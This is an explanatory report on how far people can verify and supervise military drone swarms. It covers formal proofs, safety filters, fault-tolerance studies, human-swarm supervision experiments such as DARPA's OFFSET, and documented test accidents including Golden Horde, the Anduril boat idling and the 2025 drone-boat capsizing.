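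Symmetry limits the leader's control of the first line. A and B occupy matching places in the network, so every movement of the leader pulls on both equally. In one example from Egerstedt and colleagues, six followers fall into three groups of matching members, and the leader can steer at most the average position of each group. Some networks without this symmetry can't be fully steered either.

More radio links can make steering worse. If every drone is linked to every other, a single leader controls only the average position. In the three-drone line with the leader in the middle, adding a link between A and B changes the equation for the gap between them from d′ = −d to d′ = −3d. The gap closes three times as fast, and the leader still cannot affect it.

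### "Uncontrollable" does not mean running wild

Control engineers call a system uncontrollable if the operator can't set even one of its quantities. The line with the leader in the middle is uncontrollable in this sense, yet it is about as unlikely to escape its operator as a group of drones can be. A theorem showing that a swarm is uncontrollable is therefore not evidence that the swarm will escape.

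If a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that A and B move away from the leader instead of towards it, the gap obeys d′ = +d and grows from 10 metres to about 200 metres in three seconds. The leader can't influence the gap in either version. The danger depends on whether a quantity that nobody can steer settles or grows without limit when left alone, and engineers can often calculate that before launch.

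This also qualifies the claim that emergence makes swarms unpredictable. Hälterlein himself reports that Stuart Kauffman, a leading figure in the study of complex systems, believes there is a hidden order beneath the apparent chaos. The averaging rule is a simple example, because an engineer can predict that A and B will end up side by side without knowing anything about the leader's route.

These theorems rest on assumptions that would be hard to meet on a battlefield. Rahmani and colleagues assume that the links never change and that nothing limits the leader's movements. A hill or a jammer can cut a link, and under this rule a follower with no neighbours left stops. The rule also draws all the drones towards a single point, so a real swarm needs collision avoidance, which changes the equations. Verbruggen notes that attempts to prove properties of a whole swarm with classic control models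 often fail in practice, because the members don't act in step, no member knows the state of the whole group, and designers add randomness so that the members don't all do the same thing at once.

### Testing a proof on five robots

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to violate a requirement, as well as whether it could. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, combined it with simulation and physical tests of five wheeled robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom. One safety requirement was that no robot ever enter an 85 by 185 centimetre zone beside the fire exit.

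The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation, 10 in a detailed one that included friction and collisions, and 5 with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They fed the simulation data into the model checker, which found a sequence of steps that led the swarm to break the requirement. The real robots also broke the requirement.

The methods agreed less well on how bad the problem was. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds per trial in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 seconds in reality, although the physical robots ran the same code. Five trials of randomly wandering robots are too few to establish the size of that discrepancy, and the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to certify a weapon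 by simulation alone.

The violation seems more predictable than the researchers suggest. They present it as emergent behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the robots' controllers. But the robots wandered at random through a room less than four metres across, and they had no information about where the fire exit was, since the tape on the floor was only for the human observers. One of them was bound to enter that corner eventually. The proposed remedy is a radio beacon at the exit and a rule in each robot to keep away from it.

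They also found a better example of a group effect. In the simple simulation, the robots were more often avoiding collisions than searching for coats or carrying them. The researchers warn that this could lead to livelock, in which all the robots keep moving but get nothing done.

### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A proof about five robots may not hold for fifty, and a commander might launch thirty drones one day and eighty the next. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore study a template from which any number of identical robots can be copied. For some kinds of swarm, adding robots beyond a certain number produces no new behaviour relevant to the requirement being checked, so checking swarms up to that number is enough to cover all larger ones. In other cases, a single abstract model can represent swarms of every size.

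They applied this to a flocking program in which a robot turns back when it has too few neighbours. The requirement was, roughly, that every healthy robot should always eventually rejoin the others. They then added a second template for faulty robots, which could get stuck in one direction, miscount their neighbours or fail to switch between modes of movement. The requirement held for swarms of every size when one robot in four was faulty, but it failed when one in three was, so some healthy robots might never regroup.

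Testing could never establish an exact threshold like that, but the proof applies only to robots on a very small grid, five squares by five, that wraps round at the edges. It covers a swarm of 1,000 only by putting an average of 40 robots on each square. It also sets no time limit for regrouping, so a swarm that took a week would pass.

*Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) added probabilities to the verification of swarms. Its robots search for food, with a 30% chance of finding some at each attempt, and carry it to a nest. The fault is that a robot may drop its food each time it moves. For any number of robots, the software calculates the highest possible chance that the swarm delivers two items within a given time. The model had two million states and took about 400 seconds to build, and each check then took about 5 seconds. Frequent drops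 made success less likely, but with enough time the swarm could still have a high chance of success unless the robots dropped their food every time they moved.

For a weapon, the same kind of calculation would be more useful in reverse, to give a regulator the highest possible chance that the swarm strikes outside its assigned area within an hour, however many drones take part. Lomuscio and Pirovano's method can express such a requirement, provided somebody can supply realistic probabilities for each fault. Engineers can measure how often motors fail, but they can't measure the probability that an enemy will invent a new tactic next month.

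The general problem of verifying a swarm of unknown size is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every possible swarm, however much computing power it has. Lomuscio and Pirovano explain in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that their procedure is only partial and may never finish on some swarms. But an army doesn't need to verify every possible swarm, because it can refuse to buy one that its engineers can't verify.

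Some researchers avoid the explosion by reasoning about each robot's immediate surroundings. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) uses this method for robots that neither communicate nor know where they are. The method can prove that the robots will form an intended pattern from any starting arrangement, however many robots there are. But one step of the proof, showing that they can't settle into some other pattern, still requires analyzing the whole group.

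### A speed limit near the boundary

A safety filter restricts a drone's movement, as the warhead lock restricts its attacks. It is a small program between the planning software and the motors that lets most commands through and alters any that would break a simple rule. One such rule, an example of a control barrier function, limits the drone's speed towards a boundary, in metres per second, to half its distance from the boundary in metres. At 100 metres the limit is 50 metres per second, and at 10 metres it is 5.

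If the drone flies straight at the boundary as fast as the rule permits, its distance h from the boundary obeys h′ = −0.5h. Starting from 100 metres, h = 100 × e^(−0.5t), which is 37 metres after two seconds and 0.7 metres after ten, and never reaches zero. This holds for any planner, even a buggy or malicious one, because the proof uses only the speed the filter allows.

But the drone has to be able to brake hard enough to keep to the limit. From 50 metres per second, that means braking at 0.5 × 50 = 25 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. A drone that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared needs 50² ÷ (2 × 5) = 250 metres to stop, so it would overshoot the boundary by 150 metres. The designer can fix this by also capping the speed at 10 metres per second, which reduces the braking required to 0.5 × 10 = 5 metres per second squared. A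 fixed-wing drone falls if it stops, so it needs a different rule that makes it turn away in time.

The filter also has to act often enough. If it sets the speed once a second, the drone covers half the remaining distance each time and stays inside. If it sets the speed every three seconds, a drone 100 metres from the boundary may fly at 50 metres per second for three seconds and end up 50 metres past it.

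False position data does more damage to the guarantee. Suppose an enemy's fake satellite signal makes a drone calculate that it is 60 metres farther inside the boundary than it really is. When the drone reaches the true boundary, the filter still permits 30 metres per second, and the drone may fly almost 60 metres past the boundary. A designer can allow for ordinary navigation errors by moving the programmed boundary inwards by the largest error expected, but deliberate deception can produce errors larger than any such margin. The drone therefore needs another way to check its position, such as comparing camera images with a map.

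Filters can also keep drones apart, but each drone then depends on the others. If two drones may approach each other at no more than half their separation per second, each can contribute up to half of that speed. A drone whose neighbour has a broken filter can't protect itself by hovering, because the neighbour may fly into it. In a crowd, every movement away from one neighbour may also bring a drone too close to another, and adding more filters doesn't resolve that conflict.

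### Robots that half fail

Most of these proofs describe drones that work, or that fail in ways somebody has listed. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined the possible failures of a swarm of simple wheeled robots that stay together by radio, travel to a beacon and surround it. They considered how each of six kinds of fault would affect each of five things the swarm had to do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

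A robot that failed completely caused the group the least trouble, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went round it. A robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked caused much more trouble. The others still counted it as a member and tried to stay near it, so it could hold back the whole swarm.

Bjerknes and Winfield later tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They sent ten small robots toward a beacon, disabled one or two on the way, and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They ran each case ten times.

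| Failure among the ten robots | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failure caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One robot dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

Larger swarms were less reliable in these calculations, which contradicts the usual claim that numbers make a swarm robust. A larger swarm has more robots that can fail, moves more slowly and takes longer to get clear of a failed member. If each robot ran for eight hours on average before failing, a swarm of 20 would have a reliability of about 0.9 and a swarm of 40 only 0.5. If the robots were three times as dependable, a swarm of 70 could reach 0.9. These figures extrapolate from trials with ten robots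 and apply to one flocking method, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

The findings don't transfer directly to aircraft, because a drone whose motors fail falls and can't hold the others in place. The equivalent danger would be a drone that keeps hovering after its navigation software freezes, while its radio still transmits a normal status signal. Even then, the swarm in these experiments failed by getting stuck, which is bad for the mission but is not a violent loss of control.

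Winfield and Nembrini's ratings need revising for an armed swarm. They classed a robot whose radio had failed as a minor problem because it wandered off and the others carried on without it. Seven of the nine minor effects were of this kind. But a lost drone with a live warhead may be the most dangerous member of the swarm. A swarm can be very tolerant of faults, in that it completes its task, while its stray members threaten everyone else.

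Bjerknes and Winfield suggest giving swarms something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate failing neighbours. They admit that a partly failed robot may be hard to recognise. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tests a way of dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a fault occurred. It helps less with sudden failures, such as when shrapnel hits a drone.

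Winfield and Nembrini argued that swarms with emergent behaviour should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. But they also wrote in 2005 that most of the necessary tools did not yet exist, and the later proofs mostly concern robots on small grids.

### Behaviour learned in simulation

A designer can also let software work out the drones' behaviour. In a simulation, the training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to raise a score, such as one that rewards finding targets quickly without collisions. The resulting learned policy turns what a drone senses into what it does next. It may coordinate the drones better than any rule a person would write, but it contains no explicit list of states, such as "searching" and "returning", for a model checker to work through.

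An engineer can still prove something about a simplified model of the policy, but the proof applies to the real drones only as far as the model is accurate. For example, suppose a learned policy behaves just like the averaging rule at every distance in its training data, up to 50 metres. The equation d′ = −d describes the drones well within that range. If a gust of wind blows them 200 metres apart, the equation may no longer hold, and nobody has shown that they will come back together.

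Without a proof, the engineer has to count failures in simulated missions, and ruling out rare failures takes a great many missions. If a swarm completes n independent missions without a failure, and n is large, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After a thousand missions without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% at that level of confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million missions without a failure.

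Computers can simulate three million missions, but nobody can run that many physical tests. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran five trials with real robots. Even if all five were flawless, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. The simulated missions also can't test a situation the simulator leaves out, such as an enemy who paints false markings on a roof. If the designers retrain the policy, even slightly, they have to start the count of tests again from zero.

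A safety filter is the most useful protection here because its proof doesn't depend on the planner. Whatever speed a learned policy proposes, the filter will still slow the drone near the boundary. This works for a line on a map, as long as the drone knows its position and can brake. It works less well for a rule such as "stay 50 metres from any ambulance", because the filter can measure the distance only after other software has recognised the ambulance. If that software is also a neural network and mistakes the ambulance for an army truck, the filter will not enforce the distance.

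## Experiments with people supervising swarms

A safety filter can hold a drone inside a boundary, but a person still has to give the swarm its tasks and notice when something goes wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, both in laboratories and with real robots on military training grounds. A trained commander can assign missions to about a hundred robots, but there is no comparable evidence that one person can judge a hundred attacks, which is a separate, harder task.

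### Four ways to influence a swarm

Verbruggen lists four ways to influence a swarm, and they require different skills. Suppose again that twelve drones are searching a valley for a missile launcher.

- Choosing a behaviour: the operator selects "search the eastern slope" from a playbook. This takes the least skill, but the tactics reflect what their designers had in mind, which may not be what the operator wants.
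- Changing parameters: besides the spacing between drones, the operator of a swarm that votes can change how readily each drone accepts the others' proposals. Designers mostly do this during development, because the effect on the group is hard to foresee.
- Steering selected members: flying one drone as a leader works only with constant updates and very little delay. If the picture arrives two seconds late, a drone flying at 15 metres per second is already 30 metres from where it appears to be.
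- Altering the environment: besides beacons, the operator can add a virtual predator that the drones avoid or a "pheromone" that marks ground as searched. The operator must know very well how the swarm will respond, so this suits novices badly.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) points out that most research on these methods assumes that the operator can communicate with the robots and that somebody has programmed them to obey. The paper is about animals, which nobody can program, but the first assumption also fails for drones when their communications are jammed.

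### Seeing what the swarm is doing

Operators also need to know what the swarm is doing before they can give it sensible orders, and Verbruggen reports that they struggle with this. They tend to judge a swarm by its visible shape, but a swarm in neat formation may be doing its job badly. When drones coordinate by consensus, operators can't easily see how close the drones are to agreeing.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) measured one small part of this skill. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking across a screen. The drones came in four colours, and one drone vanished partway through each clip. The participants then named its colour, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

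Adding or removing two drones between clips barely affected accuracy, but how hard the task felt seemed to lag behind the change. Ten drones tended to feel harder after a clip with twelve than after a clip with eight. When the number changed by eight or more, this lag disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

Hunt and colleagues interpret the lag as strain left over from the previous clip, but it may also be that people who have just answered "5" tend to answer close to 5 again. The participants were also not trained operators, and in a real swarm the software could often report a missing drone by itself, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in accuracy is more relevant to control than the lag, because it suggests that a supervisor may be worse at spotting trouble just after a second group of drones joins a swarm in flight.

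### When waiting beats a prompt order

Engineers measure an ordinary robot's neglect tolerance, which is how well it keeps working while nobody attends to it. Neglect is at best harmless to such a robot, but it can help a swarm that is still settling after an earlier order. Engineers call this effect "neglect benevolence".

An invented example shows how giving an order too soon can break contact between parts of a swarm. A swarm has split into two groups 90 metres apart. The front group is hovering while the rear group flies towards it at 5 metres per second, and the drones can detect one another up to 100 metres away. The operator orders the swarm to move on. The front group immediately flies ahead at 10 metres per second, but the rear group continues at its old speed for three seconds before it reacts. The gap grows by (10 − 5) × 3 = 15 metres, to 105 metres, and the groups can no longer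 detect each other. If the operator had waited ten seconds before giving the same order, the gap would have shrunk to 40 metres and then grown to only 55.

An operator watching dots on a map can't easily tell that ten seconds is the right wait. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating the wait from the time since the last order, how accurately the drones are flying in the ordered direction and how closely they are keeping together. An interface could then show when the swarm is ready for another order. Verbruggen is more pessimistic, concluding that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or split-second decisions. That would rule out much combat, at least for swarms that an operator has to steer as they fight.

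### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2017. Its final experiment took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two teams brought more than 300 ground and air robots between them, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

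No single person commanded all 300 robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. In the largest joint session, the team supplied 140 of the robots and split its half of the town between two commanders. In the other sessions, one commander had up to about 90 real robots, often with simulated ones added. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

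The commander worked in an upstairs room without a view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The commander could also add tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. A central program, the dispatcher, then picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could fly out to replace it without an order from the commander.

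This was therefore a centralised swarm with a playbook, and the results say little about the decentralised swarms that worry Verbruggen most.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. The scale ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve sessions, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, which amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the 11,804 estimates below the threshold.)

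| Session | Robots | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Varied | 3.1% |
| 11 November, 3 pm, indoors because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with important visitors watching | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors had left | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday, with strong wind and network failures | Changing mix of real and simulated | 6.1% |

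The number of robots explains little of this. The same commander was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated robots on the 11th than with up to 93 real ones on the 14th. Workload rose when the network failed and when the commander had to pick robots one at a time. One of the two commanders described feeling "red lined" after being told to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, because a wrong choice could have endangered the safety crew outside.

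The visitors' demonstration also looks like neglect benevolence. When many robots launch together they block one another, and the commander normally waits for the blockages to clear on their own. With an audience watching, the commander stepped in early and then sent out more robots, which caused more blockages. Nobody repeated the demonstration with a more patient commander, so it isn't proof. But a commander under fire would feel at least as much pressure to intervene.

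Adams stresses in the interview that the commander's overload was always brief. The longest spell, during the network failures on the 17th, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. This is reassuring about the commander's health and stamina, but less reassuring about control of an armed swarm, which could carry out a whole attack in that time.

The 3.1% figure is also rough. It comes from two people who had helped build the system and spent several hours a week using it. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for the visual part of the workload Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of somebody supervising one large drone, which can't rise when the commander's eyes are busiest. But stress raises the heart rate, which probably made some estimates too high. The commanders' ratings of their workload were mostly lower than the software's estimates.

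One failure might not have shown up in the workload figures, because a commander can be calm without being in control. Network delays at times left the display at least half a minute behind, and the team kept giving orders even though it knew it had no accurate picture of where the robots were. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in half a minute.

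The single commander also had support from other people, who changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from the programme, lists five roles: commander, operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. In that arrangement the commander set the mission but didn't directly command the swarm.

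### The trials of 2026

More recent military trials have been smaller. The British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed with two industry teams. Dstl calls the experiments successful and mentions reconnaissance as a use, but its announcement contains no figures on the operators or their workload.

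*Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a report on the Polish technology site Chip.pl, describes an American test with live warheads in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked three separate targets. It was probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind. The drones divided the work among themselves, and each would have continued its task if the operator had lost contact. The test used far fewer machines than OFFSET, whose hundred robots were unarmed.

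The Pentagon wants to close that gap. In November 2026 it announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that should let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes the statement and says the results will follow when the programme ends. The software probably comes from a $100 million competition that the Pentagon launched in January. The competition's later phases include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The Pentagon also planned an autumn demonstration in which one operator would control a swarm of one-way attack drones, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*.

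### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can supervise the fan-out, and they estimate it with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If these are 60 seconds and 10 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. After attending to one robot, the operator has 60 seconds to give six others 10 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

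The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that two drones never need help at once. It also ignores the time an operator takes to remember what each drone was doing. If that takes five seconds, each turn lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out drops to 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. Hunt and colleagues add that no single limit applies to all swarms, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

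If one person looked after 100 robots individually, spending 10 seconds on each, every robot would have to manage alone for 99 × 10 = 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes, between turns. The drones in OFFSET could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so many would have had to complete an entire flight unattended. The commanders avoided this mainly by giving orders to groups. If each tactic occupies twenty robots, a hundred robots form only five groups, which one person could supervise even by the less optimistic estimate.

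### A hundred targets in five minutes

Grouping helps much less with decisions to attack. A single order can send twenty drones to look into twenty houses, but whether each house contains soldiers or a family is twenty separate questions. Suppose a swarm finds 100 possible targets within five minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checks take 100 × 30 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, so the army needs ten people working without a pause. In general:

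people needed = number of checks × time per check ÷ time available

A lone operator would have three seconds for each target. Schwarz and Renic described American staff who approved up to 80 targets an hour, and even they had an average of 45 seconds for each. Ten people are also too few if the requests arrive in bursts, unless the drones can circle while waiting for an answer.

The difficulty of supervising a swarm depends on the number of separate targets rather than the number of drones. Fifty drones attacking one airfield may need only one check, but a swarm that spreads out over a town to look for individual vehicles is hard to supervise because each vehicle is a separate target.

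OFFSET didn't test this kind of judgement. Its "enemies", "civilians" and "bombs" were printed markers resembling barcodes, and the software looked up each one's meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software recognising real objects would probably make more mistakes, which could increase the commander's workload. The commander also couldn't rely on the drones' cameras, and a supervisor trying to tell fighters from bystanders would face the same limits. The team had tried live video in earlier experiments and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network could carry little data and the robots were often out of contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection at all.

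### Approving without judging

Even operators who have enough time to examine a machine's recommendation properly may accept it without doing so, a tendency called automation bias. If the software is right about 990 targets in every 1,000, an operator who approves everything will rarely see a reason to be more careful, but will also approve all ten mistakes. Verbruggen warns of operators working on "mental autopilot". Conversely, people who distrust a machine may reject sound advice.

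Reducing the workload only partly solves the problem. Very low workloads can harm performance as well as very high ones, according to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), because people with too little to do lose their alertness and drop "out of the loop". An operator who has spent two hours approving correct recommendations is more likely to miss the first wrong one. Verbruggen notes that switching from passive watching to active control is especially risky in an emergency, when the operator first has to work out what is happening.

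*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethical literature on drone swarms in disaster response, describes the same problem at the organisational level. Operators may remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical means of interrupting the system or disagreeing with it, and whoever was closest to the controls then tends to be blamed for a failure. The arithmetic shows how a swarm could produce this kind of nominal control.

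The experimental evidence that swarm operators approve wrong targets is still indirect. Hunt and colleagues tested whether people could spot a missing drone, and Adams and colleagues measured how hard two commanders were working. Neither group measured how often an operator approves a wrong target. An army could measure this fairly cheaply by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the operator catches. If operators catch almost none, their approval adds very little safety.

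### Deciding before launch

Optimists reply that people don't have to judge each attack in flight, because they can exercise control earlier. Engineers can test the weapon, lawyers can review it, and commanders can limit where it goes, for how long and against what. This eases the time pressure, because one person can check the same 100 targets in 50 minutes the evening before the attack, with better pictures and a colleague to consult.

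How much control this gives depends on who sets the limits. Verbruggen compares two American missile-defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, which protects ships, write new rules for each mission, and somebody has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from several pre-programmed modes. Some argue that Aegis therefore reflects the intentions of its commander, while Patriot reflects those of its designers and testers. A swarm with a fixed playbook is closer to Patriot, though an army could write limits for each mission, as Aegis commanders do.

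OFFSET offers some support for the optimists, because launching a prepared plan added little to the commanders' workload. But one commander said that a single wrong signal at the start could have very bad consequences. The same commander complained that there was no real way to amend the plan when new information came in. The commander could only add separate tactics alongside it.

Deciding beforehand therefore works best against targets that stay put. If the target is a radar station on an empty hill and the drones arrive twenty minutes after launch, a careful check the night before may well be better than a hurried one while the drones are in the air. Deciding beforehand works much worse if civilians can move in after the check, and the risk grows the longer the swarm flies or waits. If the swarm has to search for its targets, nobody can check them in advance. A commander can approve only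 a description, such as "tank", and has to rely on the software to recognise what fits it.

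## Tests and accidents with groups of military robots

Armed forces have tested groups of robots outdoors for about a decade, and some of the failures have become public. In most of them, the robots stopped when they should have moved, ran into one another, or carried out an order that someone had sent by mistake. No group is known to have developed a new behavior and kept to it against its operators' wishes. But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because armed forces reveal so little about their tests.

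### Perdix

In October 2016, the Pentagon tested a group of 103 Perdix drones that came close to the leaderless swarm critics fear. Three F/A-18 fighters released the drones over China Lake in California. William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". According to the Pentagon's announcement, the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and showed "self-healing", which roughly means that the group adjusts when a member drops out.

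The announcement describes a success and mentions no loss of control, but it doesn't state how many drones failed or whether anyone tried to stop the swarm in flight. The number of failures is especially important because self-healing can conceal them, and in an armed swarm the drones that stray could be the most dangerous. If 15 drones had strayed or fallen into the desert, the other 88 would have closed the gaps, and the swarm would have looked intact on video.

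A single flight also can't show how often such a swarm would go wrong. Even if nothing went wrong, the failure rate could be as high as 95%, by the same calculation as for the cloakroom robots. The planners had at least confined the drones to a block of airspace over a test range, so a failure would probably have done little damage.

### Two bombs that missed their chosen targets

In December 2020 the US Air Force tested bombs that could divide targets among themselves after being dropped from an aircraft. The programme, Golden Horde, used modified Small Diameter Bombs, which glide to their targets. Each carried a radio for communicating with the others, a seeker that detects GPS jammers, and a processor loaded with what amounted to a playbook, according to The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun*.

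In a test of the Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde swarming weapons, an F-16 released two bombs, and neither hit a target that the pair had selected. According to the Air Force's account, quoted in Defense.info's *Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde Swarming Weapons*, the bombs communicated and jointly selected the two most important targets. But because of a faulty software load, the selection never reached the system that steered them. Without new coordinates, both bombs struck a "fail-safe target location".

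This was therefore a malfunction, not a case of bombs disobeying people. An ordinary connection inside each bomb failed, but the part of the software that critics worry about, in which weapons choose targets together, worked. The limit that the engineers had prepared for such a case also worked.

The limit had to be in place before the drop, because the technology is meant to respond to changes "without real-time human intervention", as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) explains. A bomb that can't circle or go home has to land somewhere. Staff can clear a fail-safe location on a test range, but in a war the location would be safe only if somebody could find a place that was sure to be empty when the bombs arrived.

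The laboratory disclosed the first test's software fault within weeks. It reported success with four bombs in February 2021 and, in *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021), with six bombs in May. An Air Force story about the first test, McRell's *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (2021), says that the crews "successfully dropped" the bombs. This can be true even though the software failed, because the crews could drop the bombs successfully without the attack succeeding. However, sources disagree about where and when the test took place. McRell puts it at White Sands in New Mexico on 13 December, while Inside Defense, which reported on the Air Force's press release, puts it at Eglin in Florida on 15 December.

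### Thirty boats dead in the water

The best-documented accidents with groups of military robots happened at sea in 2025. The US Navy was trying to build a fleet of drone boats quickly, partly through Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones. Often, one company built the boat and another supplied the software that let it drive itself.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that depended on Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their instructions and automatically went into idle, according to *"We Do Fail … a Lot"* in the *Wall Street Journal* (Holliday et al., 2025). They drifted in the path of other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them in through the night, finishing at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen idled.

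Idling is a sensible default for a boat that can't interpret its commands. The operators could no longer direct the boats, but the boats sat idle. But a motionless boat can be dangerous. On Lake Erie in August 2024, a motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a small uncrewed research boat that was holding its position. The research boat's remote pilot was working from home, and its cameras were off. Federal investigators found that nobody had monitored it adequately, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The accident involved only one drone, but it illustrates nominal control, because the pilot was in charge of a boat whose surroundings he or she couldn't see.

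The Navy said its crews had handled the May exercise safely, but in the follow-up report four sailors complained of continuous safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" without an immediate correction to the software configuration.

Anduril replied that tests are meant to find faults. "We do fail … a lot", it wrote in a blog post that Chomsky describes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company runs thousands of tests a year, and it accused journalists of cherry-picking a few bad ones to condemn a whole industry. It said that a software fault had forced "several" of the boats to return to shore, and that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed. Large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, so Anduril considers them the right place for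 such problems to appear.

This is a fair defence of testing in general, since a fault that causes a night of towing in an exercise might lose the Navy a battle later. But it doesn't answer the sailors, who were objecting to the way the company ran the trial with other crews on the water, not to the software failure itself.

Most of Anduril's other publicised failures involved individual aircraft, so they provide little evidence about swarms. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes one Altius drone that nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, a second that spiralled down in a separate test, and a small helicopter drone that crashed because of a rotor problem.

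### The boat that capsized its towboat

The June 2025 accident was more frightening. Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, gives the fullest account. The drones were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot boats made by BlackSea Technologies. On the afternoon of 23 June, support boats began towing a group of them out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. Safety rules allowed the crews to switch the software on only when the drones were far enough out to sea.

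An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent one drone a message that released the safety lock keeping it out of autonomous mode, and software from the defence contractor L3Harris took over. The software required the drone to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but the drone was tied to a towboat and couldn't keep that distance.

The drone lurched forward, alternately sped up and slowed down, and crossed from side to side in front of the towboat. The captain had no way to take control of it. It capsized his boat and threw him into the water. The drone, still attached, then turned back and sped towards the boat. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone first moved. The rescued captain had no serious injuries.

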